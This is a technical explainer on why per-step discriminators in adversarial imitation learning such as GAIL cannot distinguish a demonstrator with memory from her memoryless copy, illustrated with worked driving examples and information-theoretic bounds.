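# Per-step discriminators in imitation learning and human demonstrators with memory, plans and hidden information

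## What does a per-step discriminator compare?

Imitation learning is a type of machine learning that trains a program to do a task from recordings of someone else doing it, called demonstrations. The person or program recorded is the demonstrator (most technical papers write "the expert"), and the program in training is the imitator. The main alternative is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and adjusts itself to collect more of a numerical reward. Someone has to write down that reward first, and for many tasks nobody knows how. For example, few of the many people who can drive could state a formula for good driving, but Gleave and Toyer (2022) note in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that car makers can gather demonstrations cheaply from their own customers.

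Many people want an imitator to be competent and also to stay within the range of what a human would do, because they have long experience of that range and can anticipate it. A program that maximises a hand-written reward may find strategies nobody foresaw. How far an imitator stays within the human range depends on which features of its behaviour training compares with the demonstrator's.

Adversarial imitation learning compares the imitator with the demonstrator using a classifier called the discriminator, which estimates the probability that a piece of behaviour came from the demonstrator. Training pushes the imitator towards behaviour that the discriminator cannot distinguish from the demonstrator's. In the standard design, the discriminator classifies one step at a time, meaning one situation and one action, so it is called a per-step discriminator.

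### A driver and her log

For example, a commuter's car might log a recorded state and an action ten times a second. The state could be the lane, the speed and the gap to the car ahead, and the action is what the driver did with the wheel and pedals. One complete drive is an episode, and its full sequence of states and actions is a trajectory. The history at a given moment is everything logged in that drive so far, including the current state.

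A policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. A Markov, or memoryless, policy uses only the current recorded state, so the driver pulls out with the same probability whenever the log shows the same lane, speed and gap. Under a history-dependent policy, the probabilities also depend on earlier steps. For example, if a driver hangs back for ten minutes after another car cuts in on her, her chance of pulling out can differ between two identical lines in her log.

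The standard mathematical model of the road is a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. That is an assumption about the road and the cars, and it leaves open whether the driver has a memory. For a memoryless driver, Gleave and Toyer give the probability of a trajectory $\tau$ as a product:

$$p(\tau)=p_0(s_0)\prod_{t}\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

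Here $p_0$ is the distribution of starting states, $\pi$ is the policy, and $P$ gives the probability of each next state. If the driver has a memory, $\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$ becomes $\pi_t(a_t\mid h_t)$, where $h_t$ is the history, and the other factors stay the same. The policy's trajectory distribution gives the probability of every possible complete episode.

A simplified version of the log has two states, right lane and left lane, and two actions, keep and change. Every drive starts in the right lane. At each step there, the driver changes lanes with probability 1/2, and once in the left lane she stays there. Four drives are possible over three steps: she changes at the first step (probability 1/2), the second (1/4), the third (1/8) or not at all (1/8).

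### Occupancy measures

An occupancy measure records how often each state-action pair occurs, but not the sequences in which the pairs occur. Its per-step form, which suits episodes of fixed length, is the probability of finding a given state and action at step $h$, $d_h(s,a)=P(s_h=s,\,a_h=a)$. *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) defines it as a marginal of the trajectory distribution, which is the sum of the probabilities of all episodes that contain the pair at that step. In the toy example, three of the four drives begin with "right lane, keep", so the occupancy of that pair at the first step is 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/2.

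The discounted form suits episodes with no fixed end. It adds the steps together and gives later ones less weight, through a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,P(s_t=s,\,a_t=a)$$

The first step counts in full, the next with weight $\gamma$, the one after with $\gamma^2$, so the values add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$. Multiplying by $1-\gamma$ turns them into a probability distribution, the convention in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025). With $\gamma=1/2$ and a drive that goes on indefinitely, the driver's figures are these:

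| State and action | First step | Second step | Third step | Discounted sum | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right lane, keep | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| right lane, change | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| left lane, keep | 0 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The fourth pair, "left lane, change", never occurs, so its occupancy is zero throughout. The table records how often each pair occurs, but not which pairs occur together in the same drive.

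### Generative adversarial imitation learning

The best-known algorithm with a per-step discriminator is GAIL, introduced in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016). The imitator learns from a fixed set of recorded trajectories. It cannot request more demonstrations and receives no external reward. Two older approaches fit these conditions. Behavioural cloning uses supervised learning to predict the demonstrator's action from the state, but small errors carry the imitator into states the demonstrator never visited, where it makes larger ones. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a cost function that would explain the demonstrations, and many of its algorithms must repeatedly solve a full reinforcement learning problem.

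Ho and Ermon adapted their way around both problems from image generation. In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) trained a network to produce realistic samples by pitting it against a classifier trained to distinguish its output from real data. In GAIL, the demonstrator's state-action pairs replace the real data and the imitator's pairs replace the generated samples. One round of training goes as follows.

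1. Run the current policy $\pi$ in the environment and record its episodes.
2. Cut those episodes and the demonstrations into single state-action pairs. Label the demonstrator's pairs 1 and the imitator's 0, and adjust the discriminator $D(s,a)$, whose output lies between 0 and 1, so that it separates them better.
3. Give every pair in the imitator's episodes the reward $-\log(1-D(s,a))$, which is high where the discriminator's output is close to 1.
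4. Improve the policy by a step of reinforcement learning on that reward, taking into account the rewards that follow an action as well as the immediate one. Then start again.

The labels above follow *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025). Ho and Ermon swap them, so their $D$ is one minus the $D$ used here, and they write the reward as a cost, $\log D$. The algorithm is the same either way.

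The order of the steps is lost at the second item in the list. Shuffling all the lines of the commuter's logs, even across different drives, would leave the discriminator with the same training data.

In symbols, the two programs play a game over one quantity, which the discriminator's updates raise and the policy's updates lower:

$$\min_\pi\max_D\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[\log D(s,a)]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log(1-D(s,a))]-\lambda H(\pi)$$

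The subscript $E$ marks the demonstrator. $H(\pi)$ is the policy's causal entropy, a measure of how random its choices are, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus for randomness. Ho and Ermon set $\lambda$ to zero in all but one of their tasks, which leaves only the first two terms.

### What the best possible discriminator computes

Suppose the discriminator could be any function at all, and suppose training brought it to its optimum in every round. Each state-action pair then poses its own small problem. If the pair has occupancy $\rho_E$ under the demonstrator and $\rho_\pi$ under the imitator, it contributes $\rho_E\log D+\rho_\pi\log(1-D)$ to the total. Setting the derivative $\rho_E/D-\rho_\pi/(1-D)$ to zero gives

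$$D^*(s,a)=\frac{\rho_E(s,a)}{\rho_E(s,a)+\rho_\pi(s,a)}$$

Goodfellow and colleagues proved the same result for generated images, with image distributions in place of occupancy measures. The optimal discriminator depends only on two numbers per pair, both of which are entries in tables like the one above.

In the toy example, an imitator might change lanes with probability 1/4 where the driver does so with probability 1/2. Its normalised occupancies are 0.6 for "right lane, keep" and 0.2 for each of the other two pairs, while the driver's are 1/3 for all three. The optimal discriminator returns 0.36 for "right lane, keep" and 0.625 for the other two, giving rewards of 0.44 and 0.98. With later rewards discounted by half per step, changing lanes is worth about 1.96 to this imitator and staying put about 1.10, so the policy update correctly makes it change lanes more often. However, a policy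 that maximised this fixed reward would change lanes at the first opportunity every time, unlike the driver. The algorithm therefore has to update the policy in small steps and refit the discriminator between them. Ho and Ermon use trust region policy optimisation, which limits how far each update can move the policy, to keep noise in the estimated gradients from moving it too far.

To see where the process settles, put $D^*$ back into the objective. What comes out is a distance between the two occupancy measures. Its building block is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$, which measures how badly $q$ serves as a description of data that come from $p$. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two, $m=(p+q)/2$:

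$$D_{JS}(p,q)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m)$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is zero exactly when $p$ and $q$ are the same and, with natural logarithms, never exceeds $\log 2\approx 0.69$. Since $\rho_E+\rho_\pi=2m$, the term $\log D^*$ equals $\log(\rho_E/m)-\log 2$, and $\log(1-D^*)$ equals $\log(\rho_\pi/m)-\log 2$. Averaging the first over the normalised $\rho_E$ and the second over the normalised $\rho_\pi$, then adding, gives $2\,D_{JS}(\rho_E,\rho_\pi)-\log 4$. (Ho and Ermon's definition omits the two halves, so their divergence is twice this one.) Apart from the entropy bonus, lowering the objective therefore means lowering the divergence between the policy's occupancy measure and the demonstrator's. For the hesitant imitator the divergence is about 0.036. When the divergence is zero, $D^*$ is 1/2 for every pair, so every pair earns the same reward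 and the reward no longer guides training.

Real training only approximates this. Goodfellow and colleagues note that fully optimizing the discriminator in every round would take too much computation and would overfit a finite dataset, so training alternates between the two networks. Exact matching would also be undesirable with limited data. In a large environment, most state-action pairs never appear in the demonstrations, and Ho and Ermon observe that an imitator that matched the recorded frequencies exactly could never visit those pairs.

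Ho and Ermon tested the method on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a humanoid body move, and it worked well. With 80 demonstrations of about 50 steps each, the humanoid imitator earned an average reward of about 10,200, against 9,575 for the demonstrator and 1,397 for behavioural cloning. Cloning did better on one task, Reacher, when there were few demonstrations. These scores are total rewards, so they measure how well the imitator did the task but give little evidence of whether it did the task the same way as the demonstrator. The demonstrators were policies that Ho and Ermon had trained by reinforcement learning on each task's true cost function, so the experiments included no human memory or planning for the discriminator to miss.

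### The assumption about the demonstrator

Matching occupancy measures sounds weaker than matching behaviour. Ho and Ermon nevertheless write that their method "can imitate expert policies exactly", and the warrant for this lies in their set-up. They define $\Pi$ as the set of all stationary stochastic policies, meaning policies whose action probabilities are a fixed function of the current state. Inside $\Pi$, occupancy measures and policies correspond one to one. Given an occupancy measure, the policy behind it is

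$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\rho(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\rho(s,a')}$$

and no other member of $\Pi$ has the same occupancy. In the toy example the formula gives (2/3)/(2/3 + 2/3) = 1/2 for changing out of the right lane, as it should. If demonstrator and imitator both belong to $\Pi$, equal occupancy measures mean equal policies, and equal policies in the same environment produce the same trajectory distribution. A per-step discriminator is then all anyone needs.

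The correspondence between policies and occupancy measures comes from *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (Syed, Bowling and Schapire, 2008), which states it only for stationary policies. The paper also describes a simple non-stationary policy, called a mixed policy, which picks one of several stationary policies at random when the episode starts and follows it to the end. A dataset that pools cautious and bold commuters is similar, because each drive is cautious throughout or bold throughout. Syed and colleagues show how to build a single stationary policy with the same occupancy measure as the mixture, so that measure cannot distinguish the two. More generally, the lecture notes *The Fundamental Theorem* state that every policy, however it uses the past, has a memoryless counterpart with the same discounted occupancy from a given starting distribution.

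Later work has mostly kept the assumption. Lazzati and Metelli observe that most imitation algorithms, including GAIL, look for the Markov policy that best matches the demonstrator's occupancy measure. *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* (2025) uses the one-to-one correspondence to argue that the recovered policy is unique under certain conditions on the environment. In *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2022) note that both cloning and occupancy matching can recover the demonstrator's policy from unlimited demonstrations. In their model, that policy depends on the current state and the step number.

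Letting the policy depend on the step number as well as the state is a modest extension, and a natural one when episodes have a fixed length. The correspondence between policies and occupancy measures still holds if one compares occupancy step by step. Such a policy can represent a commuter who drives more slowly in the second hour of every trip, whatever happened in the first, but not a driver who hangs back because someone cut in on her ten minutes ago.

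## Why can a memoryless policy match a demonstrator who has memory?

Per-step training can reach a perfect score even when the demonstrator has memory, because for every history-dependent policy there is a Markov policy with the same occupancy measure.

The construction is a matter of counting. Take all the moments when the demonstrator was in a given state at a given step, ignore how she got there, and find the fraction of them in which she chose each action. In symbols, with $d_h(s)=\sum_a d_h(s,a)$ for the probability of being in state $s$ at step $h$:

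$$\tilde\pi_h(a\mid s)=\frac{d_h(s,a)}{d_h(s)}$$

This policy is the demonstrator's Markov projection, or the copy for short. (In states she never reaches, any choice will do.)

For example, suppose the commuter joins the motorway from a north ramp on half of her mornings. On the other half she takes her child to school first, joins from a south ramp and is running late. The log records the ramp at the first step and "right lane" at the second in both cases. She changes lanes at once when she is late and otherwise keeps to the right. She therefore changes lanes half the time, so the memoryless copy changes lanes with probability 1/2, whichever ramp the drive began on.

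| Complete drive | Commuter | Copy |
|---|---|---|
| north ramp, then keep | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| north ramp, then change | 0 | 1/4 |
| south ramp, then keep | 0 | 1/4 |
| south ramp, then change | 1/2 | 1/4 |

In both columns, each ramp accounts for half the drives at the first step, and "keep" and "change" each have probability 1/2 at the second step.

### The proof

*A Note on Memoryless Rules for Controlling Sequential Control Processes* (Derman and Strauch, 1966) proved the theorem for systems with finitely many states and actions. The proof works forward through the episode one step at a time. $\tilde d_h$ denotes the copy's occupancy at step $h$.

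1. Both policies start from the same distribution of states, $p_0$. In each starting state the copy chooses actions with the demonstrator's frequencies, so $\tilde d_1=d_1$.
2. Suppose the two agree at step $h$. The next state depends only on the current state and action, so the probability of reaching $s'$ is $d_{h+1}(s')=\sum_{s,a}d_h(s,a)\,P(s'\mid s,a)$. The right-hand side is the same for both policies, and therefore both reach $s'$ with the same probability.
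3. In $s'$ the copy chooses $a$ with probability $d_{h+1}(s',a)/d_{h+1}(s')$. Multiplying by the probability of being in $s'$ gives $d_{h+1}(s',a)$, the demonstrator's own figure. The two therefore agree at step $h+1$, and so on to the end.

The argument places no restriction on how the demonstrator chose her actions. It does require the second item's assumption, that what happens next on the road depends only on the current state and action.

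A copy of this kind may use the step number, whereas GAIL's policies may not. For them the relevant measure is the discounted one, and the construction pools all the steps: $\tilde\pi(a\mid s)=\rho(s,a)/\rho(s)$, where $\rho(s)=\sum_a\rho(s,a)$. The proof now rests on a balance equation. Every visit to a state is either the start of an episode or the result of some earlier pair, so for any policy, with or without memory,

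$$\rho(s')=p_0(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\,P(s'\mid s,a)$$

By construction $\rho(s,a)=\rho(s)\,\tilde\pi(a\mid s)$, so the demonstrator's state occupancy solves the equation $x(s')=p_0(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}x(s)\,\tilde\pi(a\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a)$. The copy's state occupancy solves it too. Their difference $\delta$ therefore satisfies $\delta(s')=\gamma\sum_{s,a}\delta(s)\,\tilde\pi(a\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a)$. The policy and the transitions only move $\delta$ between states, so its total size is at most $\gamma$ times itself. Since $\gamma$ is less than 1, $\delta$ must be zero.

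### Looping nine times and then leaving

A small example in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman, 2022) shows what pooling the steps does to an episode. In one state there are two actions: "loop" leads back to the same state, and "exit" ends the episode. The demonstrator loops exactly $n$ times and then exits, which requires keeping count. Without discounting, her occupancy is $n$ for "loop" and 1 for "exit". The copy therefore exits with probability $1/(n+1)$ every time, and the number of loops in its episodes follows a geometric distribution:

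$$P(k\text{ loops})=\frac{1}{n+1}\left(\frac{n}{n+1}\right)^{k}$$

With $n=9$, the copy loops nine times on average, as the demonstrator does. But it leaves immediately in 10% of episodes, loops more than 20 times in about 11%, and loops exactly nine times in just under 4%.

The copy depends on the discount factor. With $\gamma=0.9$, late events count for less, and the demonstrator's single exit comes late, so the formula gives an exit probability of about 0.059 and the copy loops almost 16 times on average. With $\gamma=0.99$, it loops about 9.5 times on average. Two researchers who recorded the same person but chose different discount factors would therefore train towards different policies, and neither policy would produce her episodes.

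A policy that can use the step number can reproduce this demonstrator exactly by looping for the first nine steps and exiting at the tenth. It cannot reproduce the commuter's choice between her two ramps, because she chooses at the same step every morning.

### When the theorem holds

The recorded state and the action must together determine the probabilities of the next recorded state. This condition fails under confounding, when something missing from the log influences both the driver's action and what happens next, and the second step of the proof then fails too.

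A match is guaranteed only if occupancy is also finite. Suppose a drive never ends and the driver flips a coin at the start. On heads she stays in the right lane forever, and on tails she changes lanes at once and stays in the left lane. Without discounting, "right lane, keep" has infinite occupancy and "right lane, change" has occupancy 1/2. No memoryless policy that ignores the step number can match this. If its probability of changing lanes is zero, the occupancy of "right lane, change" is 0. If the probability is anything above zero, the policy eventually changes lanes with certainty, and the occupancy is 1. With a discount factor of $\gamma=1/2$, a memoryless policy that changes lanes with probability 1/3 at each step in the right lane matches the driver's discounted occupancy exactly.

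Laroche and colleagues require the occupancy to be σ-finite, meaning that the state-action pairs can be divided into countably many sets, each with finite occupancy. Without discounting, this condition is too weak. In *Notes on equivalent stationary policies in Markov decision processes with total rewards*, Feinberg and Sonin (1996) had already constructed transient policies, under which the expected number of visits to each state is finite, that no stationary policy matches. With infinitely many states and no discounting, the balance equation can have more than one solution, and the copy's occupancy may be a different solution from the demonstrator's. The theorem holds if the total occupancy is finite, as it is in any discounted problem and any episode with a fixed number of steps, so for recordings of people the main concern is the condition on the recorded state.

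Even when the theorem applies, it guarantees a match only for one starting distribution and one environment. The copy's action probabilities in each state are averages over the histories that lead there, weighted by how often each history occurs. Suppose the school run becomes more frequent and now happens on four mornings in five. The commuter's habits are the same, but she now changes lanes on 80% of mornings, while a copy built from her old log still does so on 50%.

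### From 1966 to continuous states

Derman and Strauch were studying optimisation under constraints, where sometimes no stationary policy can reproduce the best rule. Earlier papers had shown by example that stationary policies cannot always reach the same long-run action frequencies as policies with memory. The coin-flipping driver is an example: she spends half her long-run time in each lane on average, while a stationary policy spends all of it in one. Derman and Strauch proved that memoryless policies can match these frequencies if they can also use the step number. They noted a similar theorem by Strauch, and the handbook chapter *Total Reward Criteria* credits both works.

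Textbooks, including Puterman's *Markov Decision Processes* (1994), then repeated the result for decades. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) takes its definition of occupancy from that book's treatment of long-run averages.

Speeds and distances are continuous, so a theorem for countable states does not strictly cover a driving log. At least for discounted problems, the extension to continuous spaces is older than *On the Occupancy Measure of Non-Markovian Policies in Continuous MDPs* (2023), although Laroche and Tachet Des Combes present it there as their main contribution and write that it "has resisted until now". Feinberg, Jaśkiewicz and Nowak (2019), in *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces*, state it for Borel spaces, a broad class that includes the real numbers, and trace it through work by Piunovskiy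 in 1997, Feinberg and Rothblum in 2012 and Zhang in 2013. They add that Borkar's 1988 proof for countable states also applies, because it does not require the transition probabilities to be continuous. Feinberg and Piunovskiy (2018), in *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs*, use the same construction for undiscounted problems in which the process ends in finite expected time. Laroche and Tachet Des Combes do add a general measure-theoretic treatment and cases in which infinite occupancy makes the equivalence fail.

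The theorem was useful in the 2022 paper because reinforcement learning data often come from several policies, or from one that changes during collection. The equivalence lets an analyst treat the whole dataset as the output of a single Markov policy. Pooled human demonstrations can be treated the same way, but an imitator trained on them learns that single policy rather than the ones the demonstrators followed.

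### Episodes the copy adds

Laroche and colleagues also prove that every trajectory the demonstrator can produce remains possible under the copy. The proof is short when states are discrete. If a finite trajectory has positive probability under the demonstrator, then each state-action pair in it has positive occupancy, so the copy gives each of those actions positive probability. The environment's transitions also have positive probability. The trajectory's probability under the copy is the product of these probabilities, so it is positive.

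The reverse does not hold, because when two of the demonstrator's episodes pass through the same recorded state, the copy can arrive as in one and leave as in the other. Each of the copy's steps is one the demonstrator has taken in that state, but the complete episode may be one she would never produce. The commuter never changes lanes immediately after coming from the north ramp, but the copy does so in a quarter of its drives. The demonstrator who counts never exits after three loops, but the copy sometimes does.

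For anyone who wants an imitator to stay within the range of human behaviour, adding episodes the demonstrator would never produce is worse than omitting some of the ones she would. A policy that only omitted episodes would be less varied than she is, but every episode it produced would be one of hers.

### What happens to the discriminator

At the copy, $\rho_\pi=\rho_E$, so the optimal per-step discriminator outputs 1/2 for every pair that occurs, and training comes to rest for both networks.

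The policy update in GAIL multiplies the gradient of $\log\pi(a\mid s)$ by $Q(s,a)$, the total discounted reward expected after the pair. With a constant reward, $Q$ is the same for every action, so the update averages to zero. This is because the average of $\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)$ over the policy's own actions is $\sum_a\nabla\pi(a\mid s)$, which is zero since the probabilities sum to 1. At $D=1/2$, the discriminator's gradient is twice the difference between the average of $\nabla D$ over the demonstrator's pairs and the average over the imitator's. These averages are equal, so this gradient is zero too.

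A larger discriminator network or more demonstrations would not help, since the shuffled state-action pairs have the same distribution for the commuter and for the copy. (The argument assumes that all episodes have the same length, or that the log goes on recording a "finished" state after the exit. If the rewards simply stop at the exit, a constant positive reward favours longer episodes, and the policy drifts for a reason unrelated to the demonstrator.)

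### Is the matching policy unique?

The one-to-one correspondence between policies and occupancy measures that Ho and Ermon rely on holds only among stationary policies, so it does not contradict the theorem. When policies with memory are included, many policies can share a measure. In the looping example without discounting, any rule that loops nine times on average has occupancy 9 for "loop" and 1 for "exit". A demonstrator could toss a coin to choose between 0 and 18 loops, or draw the number of loops uniformly from 0 to 18. The copy is the only memoryless rule with this occupancy.

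The formula that recovers a stationary policy from its occupancy measure is therefore the same as the formula for the Markov projection. It returns a memoryless demonstrator's own policy, but for the commuter it returns the copy. The occupancy measure can't show whether the demonstrator had memory, because by the theorem every occupancy measure of a history-dependent policy is also the measure of some stationary policy. Occupancy matching thus recovers the demonstrator's policy if she was memoryless, but that has to be established from other evidence.

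### An imitator with memory

Giving the imitator a memory, for example with a recurrent network or a transformer that takes the whole history as input, does not ensure that it learns the commuter's policy. Such a network can represent that policy exactly, but the discriminator's objective depends on a policy only through its occupancy measure. The commuter's policy, the copy and every other policy with that measure therefore receive the same optimal score.

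An entropy bonus does select among them, and it selects the copy. For a policy with memory, causal entropy is the expected discounted sum of the entropies of its action distributions, each taken given the history so far:

$$H(\pi)=\sum_{t}\gamma^t\sum_{h_t}P(h_t)\,\mathcal{H}\big(\pi_t(\cdot\mid h_t)\big),\qquad \mathcal{H}(p)=-\sum_a p(a)\log p(a)$$

Now collect all the histories that end in the same state $s$. The copy's action distribution in $s$ is the weighted average of the demonstrator's distributions after those histories:

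$$\tilde\pi(a\mid s)=\sum_t\sum_{h_t\text{ ending in }s}w(h_t)\,\pi_t(a\mid h_t),\qquad w(h_t)=\frac{\gamma^t P(h_t)}{\rho(s)}$$

The weights add up to 1. Entropy is a concave function, which means that the entropy of an average is at least the average of the entropies. For example, if a driver changes lanes with probability 0.1 after some histories and 0.9 after others, and the two kinds carry equal weight, her average entropy is 0.33. (Entropies here are in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms.) The copy changes lanes with probability 0.5, and its entropy is 0.69. Applying the inequality in state $s$ and multiplying by $\rho(s)$ gives

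$$\rho(s)\,\mathcal{H}\big(\tilde\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big)\;\ge\;\sum_t\sum_{h_t\text{ ending in }s}\gamma^tP(h_t)\,\mathcal{H}\big(\pi_t(\cdot\mid h_t)\big)$$

Summing over states yields $H(\tilde\pi)\ge H(\pi)$. Because entropy is strictly concave, equality holds only if the demonstrator was already memoryless, meaning that her action distribution in each state does not depend on the history that led there. Ho and Ermon use a closely related inequality to prove that causal entropy is strictly concave in the occupancy measure, but they compare stationary policies with different occupancy measures, whereas $\pi$ and $\tilde\pi$ have the same one.

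The looping example shows the size of the effect. Its environment adds no randomness, so without discounting, each rule's causal entropy equals the entropy of its number of loops.

| Rule | Expected loops | Expected exits | Causal entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| exactly 9 loops | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 or 18 loops, probability 1/2 each | 9 | 1 | 0.69 |
| any number from 0 to 18, equally likely | 9 | 1 | 2.94 |
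| memoryless, exit with probability 1/10 | 9 | 1 | 3.25 |

A per-step discriminator scores all four rules equally. Any positive entropy weight $\lambda$ in GAIL's objective breaks the tie in favour of the memoryless rule, including the 0.001 that Ho and Ermon used on the Reacher task. A larger $\lambda$ may also pull the occupancy measure away from the demonstrator's, but the best policy is still memoryless, because replacing any policy that uses its memory with its Markov projection leaves the divergence unchanged and raises the entropy. The same preference applies in maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, from which Ho and Ermon derived GAIL, because the entropy term is part of the problem's definition.

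With $\lambda=0$, the outcome depends on where training starts. Ho and Ermon suggested initialising the policy by behavioural cloning, to reduce the interaction needed with the environment. A clone that takes histories as input could begin close to the commuter's real policy, changing lanes after the south ramp and keeping right after the north one. Once its occupancy matched hers, the discriminator would not push it away from that behaviour, but would not correct it if it drifted towards the copy either. An entropy bonus would push it towards the copy.

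## How different can whole episodes be when every single step matches?

Whole episodes can differ almost completely even when every step matches. The total variation distance between two distributions of episodes is the largest difference in the probabilities they give to any one event. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no episode in common. Given one complete episode, equally likely to come from either source, the best possible judge names the source correctly with probability $(1+\mathrm{TV})/2$. For a demonstrator and her memoryless copy, the distance can be arbitrarily close to 1.

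### Ten traffic islands

Suppose a one-way street has a row of $T$ traffic islands, and drivers may pass each one on either side. The street narrows to a single lane between islands, so the recorded state on approaching an island is the same whichever side of the previous one the driver took. The demonstrator tosses a fair coin before the first island to choose a side, then passes every island on that side.

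At every island, half of her drives go left and half go right, so her copy picks a side at random each time, regardless of its earlier choices. Knowing which island comes next does not help it, because the split is even at all of them.

The demonstrator has two possible drives, each with probability 1/2. The copy has $2^T$ possible drives, each with probability $2^{-T}$. The event that separates them best is "the same side throughout", which has probability 1 for her and $2\cdot 2^{-T}$ for the copy, so the distance is

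$$\mathrm{TV}=1-2^{1-T}$$

The copy changes sides with probability 1/2 at each of the $T-1$ gaps between islands, so it switches $(T-1)/2$ times on average, while the demonstrator never switches.

| Islands | Copy's drives with no switch | Copy's average number of switches | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 25% | 1 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 6.25% | 2 | 0.938 |
| 10 | 0.2% | 4.5 | 0.998 |
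| 20 | 0.0002% | 9.5 | 0.999998 |

With ten islands, a discriminator that sees whole drives is right 99.9% of the time, while a per-step discriminator does no better than chance. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is zero over state-action pairs but 0.686 over whole drives, close to its maximum of 0.693.

The gap is this large because the log doesn't record the choice. If the street had two separate lanes all the way, the recorded state would include the lane after the first island, and the copy would stay in it.

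### One inspection per run

A lorry driver makes ten stops on each run and checks the straps on his load at exactly one of them, which he picks at random. The recorded state at every stop is "stopped", which doesn't show whether he has already done the check. He checks the straps at any given stop on 10% of runs, so a policy that copies him does so with probability 0.1 at every stop.

| Checks in one run | Driver | Copy |
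|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 34.9% |
| exactly one | 100% | 38.7% |
| two or more | 0% | 26.4% |

The demonstrator and the copy both average one check per run. The event "exactly one check" separates them best, and the distance between them is 1 − 0.387 = 0.61. As the number of stops grows, the share of the copy's runs with no check approaches $1/e$, about 37%, and the distance rises only slightly, toward 0.63.

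If the logged state included one more field, recording whether the driver had already checked, a memoryless policy that knew the stop number could reproduce the driver's behavior exactly. If the check had not been done before stop $t$, the policy would do it there with probability $1/(11-t)$, which reaches 1 at the last stop.

### The divergence as a sum over steps

For an arbitrary demonstrator, the Kullback–Leibler divergence gives a formula that splits the gap into steps. Take one complete episode $\tau$ and compare its probability under the demonstrator, $P_E(\tau)$, with its probability under the copy, $\tilde P(\tau)$. The factors for the starting state and the transitions are the same in both, so they cancel and only the action probabilities remain:

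$$\log\frac{P_E(\tau)}{\tilde P(\tau)}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi_t(a_t\mid h_t)}{\tilde\pi_t(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

Averaging over the demonstrator's episodes turns the left side into the divergence. It turns each term on the right into a conditional mutual information:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_E\,\|\,\tilde P)=\sum_{t=1}^{T} I(A_t;H_t\mid S_t)$$

Here $A_t$, $H_t$ and $S_t$ are the action, history and state at step $t$, treated as random variables. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) describes mutual information as the divergence between the distributions of one variable with and without conditioning on another. In this case the variable is the action, and the demonstrator's distribution uses the history while the copy's uses only the state.

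Each term is also a difference between two uncertainties:

$$I(A_t;H_t\mid S_t)=\mathcal{H}(A_t\mid S_t)-\mathcal{H}(A_t\mid H_t)$$

The first entropy is the uncertainty about the next action given only the current line of the log. The second is the uncertainty given the whole episode so far. A term is zero exactly when the earlier lines do not improve the prediction.

At the first island there are no earlier lines, so the term is zero. At every later island, someone who sees only "island ahead" has one bit of uncertainty about her choice (the uncertainty of a fair coin toss), while someone who saw the previous island knows her choice. The total is $T-1$ bits. A direct count gives the same total, since each of the demonstrator's two drives has probability 1/2 under her policy and $2^{-T}$ under the copy, and $\log_2(2^{T-1})=T-1$.

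For the strap check, the term is again zero at the first stop. It grows to 0.47 bits at the tenth, where the earlier stops determine whether the driver checks the straps. Each of the driver's possible runs has probability 0.1 under the driver and 0.0387 under the imitator, and the terms add up to the base-2 logarithm of that ratio, 1.37 bits.

Each term is at most the logarithm of the number of available actions, and the first term is always zero. With two actions, the divergence between any demonstrator and the copy is therefore at most $T-1$ bits, and the driver with the islands reaches this maximum.

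Weak dependence on the past can also add up. An hour logged at ten steps a second has 36,000 steps, so if the past contributes a thousandth of a bit at each step, the total is 36 bits. For processes that run indefinitely, *A Generalized Framework for Kullback-Leibler Markov Aggregation* (2017) uses the divergence per step to measure how close a process is to a Markov chain.

Summing the differences in uncertainty shows that, without discounting, the divergence equals the copy's causal entropy minus the demonstrator's. This also holds for a copy that ignores the step number and pools all the steps. For the demonstrator who always loops nine times, the divergence is 3.25 − 0 = 3.25 nats. The copy loops exactly nine times with probability $e^{-3.25}$, which gives the same divergence. An entropy bonus in GAIL's objective therefore favours the copy more strongly the worse the copy describes the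 demonstrator's episodes.

### From divergence to distance

A small divergence guarantees a small total variation distance. Pinsker's inequality, which *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* states for divergences in bits, is

$$\mathrm{TV}\le\sqrt{\tfrac{\ln 2}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}}$$

For the strap check, the bound is 0.69 and the true distance is 0.61. For ten islands, the bound is 1.77, which is uninformative because it exceeds the largest possible distance.

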